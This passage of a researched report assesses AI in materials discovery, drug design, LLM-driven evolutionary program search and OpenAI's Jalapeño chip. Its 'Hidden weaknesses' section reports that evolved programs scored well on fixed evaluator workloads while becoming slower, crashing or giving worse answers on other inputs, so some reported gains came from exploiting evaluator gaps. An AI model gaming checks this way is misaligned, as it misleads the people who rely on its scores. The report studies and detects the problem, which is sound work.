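Much of the disagreement concerns disorder. The databases list crystals in which each position belongs to one element, but in many real crystals two elements share a set of positions at random. A program limited to ordered crystals can predict an ordered version of such a crystal and count it as a new material, although chemists have known the disordered version for years. The critics concluded that about two thirds of the A-Lab's products were probably known disordered compounds, and that most of the rest had also appeared in earlier reports. Robert Palgrave of University College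 London, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the software's X-ray analysis was at "completely novice human level".

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied in December 2023 that a person could certainly do a better analysis, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In *Author Correction*, the team's formal answer in 2026, Szymanski and colleagues write that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After analysing the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and found the X-ray evidence inconclusive for four. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, counting partly disordered versions as successes.

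An independent check supports the critics on novelty. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 of the A-Lab's reported products with a database of known crystals and found known disordered counterparts for 22. In a sample of 50,000 GNoME predictions, the same method found such counterparts for only 0.73%. The low rate doesn't show that the other predictions are sound, because the method can only match crystals that someone has reported, and many of the predictions involve combinations of elements that chemists have barely explored.

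The A-Lab showed that robots can choose recipes and make many inorganic compounds with little human help, succeeding about twice a day. The team hadn't established that the materials were new, so the project didn't show that AI had sped up the discovery of new materials.

### Thirty-four predictions tested at Florida

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida ran a stricter test in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026). They took 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable, melted each compound's elements together with an electric arc, and examined the products with X-rays.

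| What formed | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure, or another ordered structure | 8 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several separate substances | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Three of the eight successes had appeared in earlier reports that the team found only afterwards. Three others, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were entirely new, so the team attempted about 11 predictions for each new compound. Rapid cooling may have contributed to some failures, since it can preserve disorder. But two compounds still lacked the predicted order after a week at 1,000 °C.

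Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were also stable according to one and unstable according to another. An evaluator this uncertain is a poor guide to what a laboratory should make, even if it is fast.

Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three checks would have improved the choice of compounds. The compound should be clearly stable, a separate model should predict a low chance of disorder, and the atoms should return to their places after a small disturbance. Eleven of the 34 compounds met all three conditions. Eight of those formed, and none of the other 23 did. The result is promising, but the team derived the rule from these same compounds, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

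Searches guided by specialist knowledge can succeed even more often. An earlier group, which Di Gianluca and colleagues cite, searched one chemical family whose rules chemists understand well and made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted. Another group tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and made none.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

These experiments test predictions one by one, but for a while economists thought they also had evidence from a whole research department. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted the paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had supposedly given an AI design tool to 1,018 materials scientists in randomly timed waves. Discoveries of materials reportedly rose by 44%, patent filings by 39% and new product prototypes by 17%.

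In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT stated that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data behind those figures, or in the truth of the research. The figures would otherwise have been the best available evidence that machine-driven design shortens the time from idea to product, but they cannot be used even as a rough estimate.

No comparable experiment has replaced it, and the large recent studies measure publications instead. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, in a 2026 *Nature* paper based on about 41 million articles, found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied shrank slightly. The difference in output may arise because more productive scientists are more likely to adopt AI, and publishing more papers does not necessarily lead to more working technologies, such as batteries.

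### Rentosertib from target to trial

Rentosertib is a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. Insilico Medicine developed it using two AI systems. One identified the protein TNIK as a promising target, and the other generated small molecules that would fit into a pocket of the protein and block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further development.

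*TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, compares the 18 months with a usual three to five years, which implies a saving of 1.5 to 3.5 years. The 18 months included laboratory and animal experiments as well as computing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, another review, warns that the time and cost figures are the company's own. There was also no second team working on the same target without AI.

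Human trials began with 78 healthy volunteers, to check the drug's safety and how the body processes it. A second safety trial in China gave similar results. The next trial, also in China, enrolled 71 patients. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers randomly assigned them to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The trial mainly assessed safety, and the drug was generally well tolerated, with some cases of liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

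The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports an average gain of 98.4 millilitres for patients on 60 milligrams once a day and an average loss of 20.3 millilitres for those on placebo. Doctors regard a change of about 80 millilitres as large enough to matter to a patient. The result is encouraging and comes from a randomised trial, but each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have changed the averages considerably. The trial also lasted only twelve weeks, which is short for a disease that progresses over years.

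Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the start of a larger trial in July, and the company reported the first patient's dose on 9 September. It had selected the molecule in early 2021, so testing had already taken more than five years, several times as long as the design work. The drug still had to complete the trial and win approval.

### Whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often

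One successful drug can't show whether AI improves the odds, because companies publicise their successes. In a 2024 paper, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues attempted a broader count. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase II, which gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, four of ten had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs.

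With only ten drugs, the true phase II rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The pattern still makes sense, because a program can learn from existing data which molecules are likely to be toxic or break down too quickly, but whether blocking a particular protein helps patients is often unknown until someone tries it. There is even less evidence on phase III. Insilico describes the rentosertib trial as the first phase III trial of a drug designed with generative AI, and it has no results yet.

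### How testing limits the gain

In *Artificial intelligence and the future of design*, Bruner (2016) noted that design software could generate and test a model in seconds, while laboratory experiments might take years, even with automated equipment. Faster computers have widened this difference. GNoME's neural network can reject a candidate almost immediately, while the Florida team kept some samples in a furnace for a week.

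Automation can shorten physical work too. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. But 11 of the 17 compounds it failed to make involved reactions too slow for its standard four-hour heating. When the researchers ground up some of the failed samples by hand and reheated them at higher temperatures, two more of the intended compounds formed. Robots can run more furnaces at once, but speeding up a slow reaction requires changing its conditions.

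Tests in people are harder to shorten. A trial that measures the effect of 12 weeks of treatment takes at least 12 weeks, plus the time needed to recruit patients and follow them up. If rentosertib's design phase had taken one day instead of 18 months, the drug would have reached patients less than 18 months earlier.

When tests are slow, choosing better candidates can save more time than designing them faster. If 40% of drugs pass phase II, a company needs an average of 2.5 trials for each success. If 60% pass, it needs about 1.7, even though each trial takes just as long. The Florida team made 34 attempts to get eight ordered compounds, and its three checks would have reduced that to 11. To speed up these technologies substantially, a design program would have to predict which candidates will fail, which requires results from physical tests, including the failures that researchers often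 leave unpublished.

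## Language models inside evolutionary search, 2022 to 2026

Software is much easier to test than a drug or an engine, because a computer can often run and score a new program within seconds. Producing useful variants has been harder, because most random changes to a program break it. Since 2022, researchers have used language models to propose changes instead.

### Mutations from a language model

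Genetic programming relies on mutation rules that researchers write by hand. Novikov and colleagues point out that good rules are hard to design and may miss important features of a field. A language model has been trained on a great deal of code and technical writing, so it can try techniques that people have found useful elsewhere.

In one example, the program to be improved was an image classifier, a neural network with three processing blocks. The language model replaced the three blocks with six, with the explanation that a bigger network could learn more complex features. Bigger networks are more prone to memorising their training examples, so the language model also switched to a training method that discourages this. The two edits are in different parts of the file, and random mutation would almost never produce both at once.

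Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who had developed novelty search, were among the first to use language models in evolutionary search. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), they and their colleagues mutated Python programs that built simulated walking robots, using a model trained on programmers' edits.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch followed in 2023. A person wrote most of a program, and FunSearch evolved a single function, usually 10 to 20 lines long, inside it. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, the problem of finding the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It also found better rules for packing items into bins. But it needed millions of proposals from a small language model, and larger models brought no benefit. Each evaluation also had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor.

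AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, can edit hundreds of lines of code in any programming language and needs only thousands of proposed programs. It also does better with stronger language models, so it should improve as they do.

### AlphaEvolve's cycle

In more detail, AlphaEvolve's cycle of prompting, editing and scoring works like this:

1. The user writes an evaluator and a seed program, and marks which parts of the program may change. The seed has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number.
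2. The database supplies one program to improve and several others for inspiration. AlphaEvolve puts them into a prompt with their scores, some instructions and any background the user provides, such as a research paper. A language model can also suggest better instructions, which evolve in a separate database.
3. A language model replies with edits, each of which quotes the exact lines to remove and gives their replacements. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for large numbers of quick proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
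4. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with small, easy tests so that it can discard bad candidates cheaply. It can return several scores. If a quality is hard to calculate, such as simplicity, another language model can grade it.
5. The database stores the program and its scores. To preserve variety, it keeps good programs of different types, even if one type scores higher overall, and divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. A program with an unusual idea can therefore become a parent before it is the best.

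Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, which gives the language model more varied examples.

### Evolving a solution or a program that searches for one

Suppose the task is to connect 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a loop of three or four links. A traditional search would start with a random network and add or remove links. FunSearch would instead evolve a program that builds the network. Georgiev and colleagues argue that evolving programs helps because short programs can often describe the best mathematical objects, but usually can't describe the mediocre networks where a traditional search gets stuck.

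When the best network has no short description, AlphaEvolve can evolve timed search programs instead. Each new program starts from the best network so far and is scored on how much it improves that network. Programs that make large changes tend to do well early, and those that make fine adjustments do well later. The final network may come from a chain of search programs, none of which could have found it alone.

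Mathematicians can study the final network, but the programs that found it are often hard to interpret. Mathematicians who want a general rule can ask for one program that builds good networks of any size, and score it on many sizes at once. Georgiev and colleagues found this approach harder, but it led to some of their most interesting results.

### The results Google reported in 2025

The best-tested result concerns Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of processor capacity while it still has free memory, it can't accept another job and the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found this rule for ranking the machines that could take a job:

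score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A job that would use half of each scores −3. A job that would use 90% of the processor capacity but only 10% of the memory scores about −10.1, so Borg will usually send it to another machine.

Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it in all its data centres. Measurements there showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that the rule had been in use for more than a year. The gain is strong evidence because it was measured in normal operation and compared with the rule Google was already using.

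The second result was a faster kernel, a small program that runs one heavy calculation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, the language model that AlphaEvolve uses. AlphaEvolve changed the rule for dividing each multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster on average than it was with the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% increase in speed cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%, so the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. The search took days. The same work takes engineers several months according to the white paper, or weeks according to Google's announcement.

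AlphaEvolve also sped up the FlashAttention kernel by 32% in a setup Google uses to run a trained model on graphics processors, and it sped up the code around that kernel by 15%.

The finished TPU would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve's change to one of its circuits. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently.

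The best-known mathematical result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which was found by a search program that AlphaEvolve evolved. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it at two levels multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. A method with 47 already existed, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1. Other earlier methods with fewer than 49 do not extend to larger matrices.

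The new method extends to larger matrices. For matrices of 1,024 rows and columns, a computer would apply it at five levels, which takes (48/49)^5, or about 90%, as many multiplications as Strassen's method. That doesn't make it 10% faster, because additions and moving data also take time. The seed program went through 15 successive mutations before it found the method. These included adding random noise and penalising answers whose entries were far from whole numbers or half-integers.

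### Google's figures for 2026

Google DeepMind published a second set of results in May 2026 but did not update the 0.7%, 23% or 1% figures. It is therefore unclear whether repeated searches keep improving the same system or soon stop finding improvements.

The new figures mostly concern other systems. Google's Spanner database writes more data than users ask it to store, and AlphaEvolve reduced the ratio between the two by 20%. It also suggested compiler strategies that reduced the storage space software needs by nearly 9%. Google now uses it regularly in designing TPUs, but gives no figure for the benefit to the chips.

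Some outside companies reported larger gains. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained and ran some of its models about four times as fast. Specialists had already spent years working on Google's scheduler and kernels, so these probably had less room for improvement. FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4% and saved over 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the routes totalled only about 145,000 kilometres a year.

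Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, with charges that depend on task size and search length, according to IT168's *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线* (2026).

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported its failures as well as its successes. Their test is therefore more informative than Koza's list of human-competitive results, which left out failed attempts. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average.

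Many of the improvements were small. One task was to find the smallest set of points in a three-dimensional grid that contains a line in every direction. The grid has p positions along each side, where p is prime. AlphaEvolve found a set of about p³/4 + 7p²/8 points that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Those two largest terms were already known, and AlphaEvolve improved only the smaller terms. Another Google system, Deep Think, derived a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

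In a related experiment, a hint improved AlphaEvolve's result. The task was again to find a small set of points, this time in a flat grid with q² positions, where q is the square of a prime. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve removed a number of points from the grid proportional to q log q. When the researchers told it that removing q^(3/2) was possible, which is far more when q is large, it soon came close and eventually reached that number. Researchers can't give such a hint for an open problem because they don't know what is possible.

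Georgiev and colleagues also found that experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. It was good at combining standard ideas in ways people had not had time to try. It did worse when small improvements did not raise the score, and the researchers think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

Expensive models were not always necessary. On one fairly easy problem, a model that cost 15 to 30 times less needed only about twice as many calls, and a few dollars were enough to beat the published record. On a harder problem, however, the cheaper model failed to find the most elaborate constructions.

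The few hours of preparation may understate the human work, because a user may need much longer to learn what to ask for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes people who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions.

OpenEvolve, an open-source program based on AlphaEvolve, has produced similar results cheaply. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, looked for grids of 0s and 1s with as many 1s as possible, where no three rows and three columns have a 1 at all nine crossings. For three grid sizes, they found grids that reached the known upper limit, which settled the maximum for the first time. An 11-by-21 grid, for instance, can hold at most 116 ones. The search cost less than $30 for each size.

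OpenEvolve also ran on seven grid sizes for which the answer was already known. It reached that answer for four and fell short for three, so its best grids for the 41 unsettled sizes may not be optimal.

### Agentic Architect and processor components

In *Agentic Architect*, Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, used language models to evolve three processor components:

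- A prefetcher predicts which data a program will need and loads it early.
- A cache replacement policy decides what to discard when the processor's fast local memory is full.
- A branch predictor guesses which instructions will come next when a program can take more than one path, so that the processor can start on them early.

Engineers can describe all three in fairly short code. The user supplies a seed design, a goal, a set of training workloads and limits on chip area and power. After each edit by the language model, a hardware model rejects designs that exceed the limits. Without this check, a search could raise performance just by adding memory. A simulator then runs the remaining designs on traces, which are recordings of what real programs did. The next prompt includes each design's score and details such as how often the processor failed to find data in its cache.

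The team tested the final prefetchers and replacement policy on 213 traces and compared them with the best published designs it had evaluated:

| Component | Published design | Gain on one core | Gain on four cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level prefetcher | MLOP | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Second-level prefetcher | SPP+PPF | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Cache replacement | Mockingjay | 1.4% | 1.7% |

These averages include the traces used in training, but the evolved designs also kept their advantage on workloads not used in training. The new replacement policy beat Mockingjay overall because it performed more evenly across workloads, especially those not used in training. The first-level prefetcher used 3.7% more cache area than MLOP, and the replacement policy used 0.4% more than Mockingjay, so the gains did not come mainly from extra hardware.

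The goal for the branch predictor was performance per watt. The resulting design had 97.6% of the performance of TAGE-SC-L, a leading published design, in about a tenth of the area, but it used only 4.6% less power.

Starting from a stronger design did not always produce a better result. The first-level prefetcher evolved from an advanced design, but the best second-level prefetcher evolved from a very basic one. The replacement policy began as a simple rule that discards whatever the processor has gone longest without using, and evolved to rank data by how much waiting time each item was likely to save. Most of the evolved designs combined known mechanisms, much as AlphaEvolve combined standard ideas in mathematics.

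This is good evidence that machine search can improve on published designs for small, well-defined components. But the results come from simulations, and manufacturers' own designs, which are mostly secret, may be better than the published ones. The gains may also overlap if one chip uses all the components.

### Repeated sampling on the same budget

When evolutionary search with a language model improves a program, some of the improvement may come from the model alone. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this with two simple methods. Repeated sampling means prompting a language model for a complete program many times and keeping the best. Sequential sampling means prompting the model for a batch of programs, showing it a random selection of those that ran without errors, regardless of their scores, and prompting it for another batch.

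They compared repeated and sequential sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system from Sakana AI, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had $20 per problem, the same instructions and models from the same family. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. Risi works at Sakana AI, so the team had no obvious reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad. But the team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected some of the comparisons.

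How people stated a problem often mattered more than the search method. On one problem where lower is better, the record before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of solutions, and ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods all reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. This change improved the result about 20 times as much as the earlier searches had. Expert advice in the instructions also helped. When packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with its standard instructions, which include such advice, but in only one of three with minimal instructions.

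Two comparisons support the use of evolution. Novikov and colleagues tested a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the language model the same seed program every time. It did clearly worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared methods for writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while evolution kept improving.

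Differences in budget may explain part of the disagreement. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary methods on five tasks, varying both the number of separate runs and the length of each run. The ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the method that was worst with a single run was the best with forty. A comparison at $20 is therefore weak evidence about which method would do best at $2,000.

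Results on the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions suggest that some tasks need a budget of more than $20. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. In the test by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 spheres and both simple methods reached 438.

The same caution applies to tests that favour one evolutionary system over another. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system of the same name beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the two simple methods did worse than the competing methods on the three kinds of task it examined, but its own preferred method is also simple.

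The success of sequential sampling casts doubt on elaborate rules for choosing which earlier programs to reuse. It doesn't show that reuse is pointless, because sequential sampling also reuses earlier programs. Anyone who claims that evolution caused an improvement should compare evolution with simple sampling at several budgets.

### Hidden weaknesses in evolved programs

An evolved program can score well on the evaluator's workloads but badly on others. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such cases. It runs the original human-written program and the evolved one on the same valid inputs, searching for those on which the evolved one crashes, gives a worse answer, or needs much more time or memory.

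Researchers tested 30 evolved programs, covering five computing tasks, three evolutionary systems and two language models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6), and found 49 distinct weaknesses. In 25 cases the evolved program was much slower than the original on some input, in 11 it used much more memory, in seven it failed outright and in six it gave a worse answer.

One task was to assign AI models to graphics processors. The original 45-line program goes through the models once and gives each to the least loaded processor. With 100 models and 1,000 processors, that takes about 100,000 comparisons. OpenEvolve produced a version that scored higher, but for every processor it considered, it also checked all the others, which takes about 100 million comparisons. Engram, another evolutionary system, produced a 456-line program that tried many arrangements and repeatedly swapped models between processors.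 In a real data centre, demand could change before such a program finished.

AIChilles looks for the worst inputs, some of which may be rare in practice. It looks only for cases where the evolved program does worse, and a new program written by a person might have similar faults. But all the evolved programs came from searches that rewarded good scores on a fixed set of workloads, and the developers of two of the systems agreed that a stronger search could expose more gaps in the evaluator.

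Zhou and colleagues tried warning the language model in its instructions, but this did not prevent the problem. They also tried running AIChilles during the search and penalising programs with weaknesses. This prevented the problem but reduced the gains, and in some cases the best remaining program was close to the original. Some of the reported gains had therefore come from making programs less reliable.

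Google's scheduling rule is less exposed to this danger. It is a short formula that only ranks machines already able to run a job, so a bad ranking can waste capacity but can't put a job where it doesn't fit. Google also tested it on new workloads and measured the gain after installing it.

### Building a reliable evaluator

AlphaEvolve relaxed FunSearch's requirement that evaluations finish within minutes, but someone still has to write a test that rewards the right thing. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *GoalEvolve* when they evolved software for chip layout. An edit that improves timing at one stage can crowd the wiring and make the finished layout worse. So they ran the whole layout process for every candidate and scored the final result, which takes longer but avoids rewarding edits that improve one stage at the expense of another. On three chip designs, their system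 reduced total timing violations by 26% more than OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the same budget.

Random variation in scores can also mislead a search. Gideoni and colleagues tested searches that design AI agents by arranging a series of language-model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. The searches chose the arrangements with the highest accuracy over three trials. Their accuracy fell when the researchers repeated the test ten times, because a search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick lucky ones. All the chosen arrangements did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

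Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, sped up programs that calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The evaluator had to be especially careful because a small error could make these programs insecure. For one encryption scheme, it encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate program, decrypted the output and compared it with the correct answer. It then measured the speed of the programs that passed on real TPUs. Within 24 hours on 100 chips, AlphaEvolve made one operation 2.5 times as fast and two others 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The largest saving came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats. A programmer still had to review the final code, because the tests covered only a sample of possible inputs.

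A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification for every input, and in formal verification a computer checks that proof. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes how teams of Gemini 4 agents improved algorithms for quantum computers with the help of formal verification. For a simulation of nuclear fusion, the agents reduced a combined measure of qubits and operations by a factor of 11.8, according to figures quoted in らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026). The algorithm would still need 4,338 error-corrected qubits, down from 5,650. People still have to write a specification of what they want, and many engineering goals, such as running quickly on next year's workloads, are hard to state in a form that a computer can prove.

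## AI models that help design the chips they run on, 2025 and 2026

Google was already manufacturing AI chips with AlphaChip's layouts before 2025, but AlphaChip handles only one stage of chip design. In 2025 and 2026, several companies began using language models at many stages of designing chips that would run language models. The best-documented case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, announced in June 2026. It is an inference chip, meaning it runs trained models, for example to answer ChatGPT users.

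### Who designed Jalapeño

OpenAI's engineers did the core design, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom, which develops custom chips for other companies, prepared the design for manufacturing and supplied the networking. OpenAI (2026) credits Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, with work on the boards and racks.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes what its models did:

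- They explored different ways to implement parts of the chip.
- They rewrote arithmetic circuits so that more computing power would fit on the chip.
- They shortened the cycle of measuring, verifying and changing the design.
- Newer models wrote and tuned kernels for the finished chip.

The design work started in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a fairly old model by the time the chip appeared. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, said his engineers used "hundreds" of AI agents at a time. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that these agents ran verification, reduced circuit area and worked on timing closure, which means adjusting a design until every signal arrives on time. Ho added that the work is much less straightforward than writing software. A change that makes a circuit smaller can also make a signal late, so a successful edit has to pass several checks.

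OpenAI's team began designing its chip without a complete specification. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, it described repeatedly simulating workloads, changing the RTL, measuring the result and verifying it. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the team was still making major changes on the day it froze the RTL.

### Smaller arithmetic circuits

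Jalapeño does most of its arithmetic in matrix units, which multiply grids of numbers, and vector units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. Both contain many copies of small circuits such as adders and multipliers, so making one of these circuits slightly smaller saves space in every copy.

凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on a technical account that OpenAI published in November, gives two examples. The models redesigned a multiplier so that it took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. They also made an adder about 15% smaller without slowing it down. The savings for whole units were somewhat lower:

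| Part | Reported effect of the models' changes |
|---|---|
| Matrix unit | About 10% smaller |
| Vector unit, August figure | About 8% smaller |
| Vector unit, November figure | About 13% less standard-cell area |
| Selected kernels | 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as expert-written versions |

The August figure for the vector unit comes from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which visited OpenAI's laboratory. The two figures may measure different things, because the November figure covers only standard cells and a vector unit can also contain blocks of memory. If standard cells made up 60% of the unit, a 13% saving in their area would make the whole unit about 8% smaller.

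OpenAI reports that tests of the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. These tests can show that the new circuits work, but nobody manufactured a chip with the old circuits for comparison. The size of the saving also depends on how good the old circuits were. Shan and colleagues call them the "initial" blocks, which could mean early drafts. According to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that people had already optimised the components and that human designers would have needed weeks to find the models' improvements.

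OpenAI's work with the chip company AMD started from a stronger baseline, because AMD had already optimised the designs for a commercial product. The models rewrote the RTL for important blocks of AMD's leading graphics processor and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%, though the average gain was presumably lower. For blocks of AMD's next general-purpose processor, the gains were below 10%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that AMD has used some of the changes in a chip it recently sent to be manufactured. By OpenAI's own estimate, the collaboration made about a year's worth of design progress in under five months.

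In the same November account, OpenAI describes models improving open-source processor cores and designing a core from a specification. This suggests the approach isn't limited to one company's circuits, although a core is far less than a complete chip.

### Kernels for a new chip

A new chip has no library of kernels, so it can't run a model efficiently until someone writes them. OpenAI's engineers designed Jalapeño with this problem in mind. They kept data in memory close to the cores that use it and required programs to specify when cores communicate. Programmers then have to decide where each piece of data goes and when it moves, which is tedious, but a program can search through the possibilities.

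ServeTheHome reports that the AI system starts with a correct kernel and then looks for a faster version. Some kernels are about 3,000 lines long. Shan and colleagues describe automatic checks that catch wrong answers and a simulator that predicts the real chip's speed to within 5%. OpenAI's team can therefore evaluate a new kernel quickly, without waiting for new hardware.

The kernels that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' handled two parts of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with freely available weights. The whole model sped up by less because its other parts also take time. The experts' kernels were probably not close to the best that people could write, since engineers had been able to test on the chip for only a few months. At some settings, Jalapeño's total output more than doubled in under two weeks while Shan and colleagues followed the work.

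OpenAI also used its coding agent, Codex, to prepare three models that were not in the chip's original production plan, and all three performed well within two months. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI had no kernels for a special calculation in one of them, DeepSeek R1, until it started the benchmark tests. They think AI could weaken the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software programmers use on its chips, by quickly writing the software a new competitor lacks.

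### What accounts for the chip's performance

Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three openly available models. Its response times were 1.7 to 3.6 times shorter. These results are for the entire chip and its software, and AI's changes to the arithmetic units explain only a small part of them. Even if matrix units filled the whole chip, making each one 10% smaller would leave room for only about 11% more units. The changed circuits also used less power, but OpenAI did not say how much less.

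Many other design choices contributed. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* cites the emphasis on keeping data close to where the chip uses it, and the 3-nanometre manufacturing process. Jalapeño also uses HBM4, a newer type of memory than the Blackwell chips have. Chips running language models often wait for data from memory, so faster memory can raise performance whether or not AI helped design the arithmetic circuits.

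Jalapeño's lead over Nvidia's Blackwell on DeepSeek R1 shrank when the Nvidia system used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several words ahead and the large model checks them together. The lead fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times the work per watt, and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in response time. Jalapeño did not use the technique in these tests and would probably gain from it too.

Shan and colleagues argue that the fairer comparison is with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, which has the same type of memory. By their calculation, Jalapeño does more work per megawatt than Rubin did in the best results published by July 2026, and its output costs about the same. OpenAI supplied all the Jalapeño figures, although SemiAnalysis watched some of the tests in person. The tests used short, single requests. Agents that work through long tasks put more strain on the memory and networking, and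 SemiAnalysis hadn't yet seen results for that kind of work.

### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (Lorica, 2026), the interviewer tells Ho that he has also heard 19 months.

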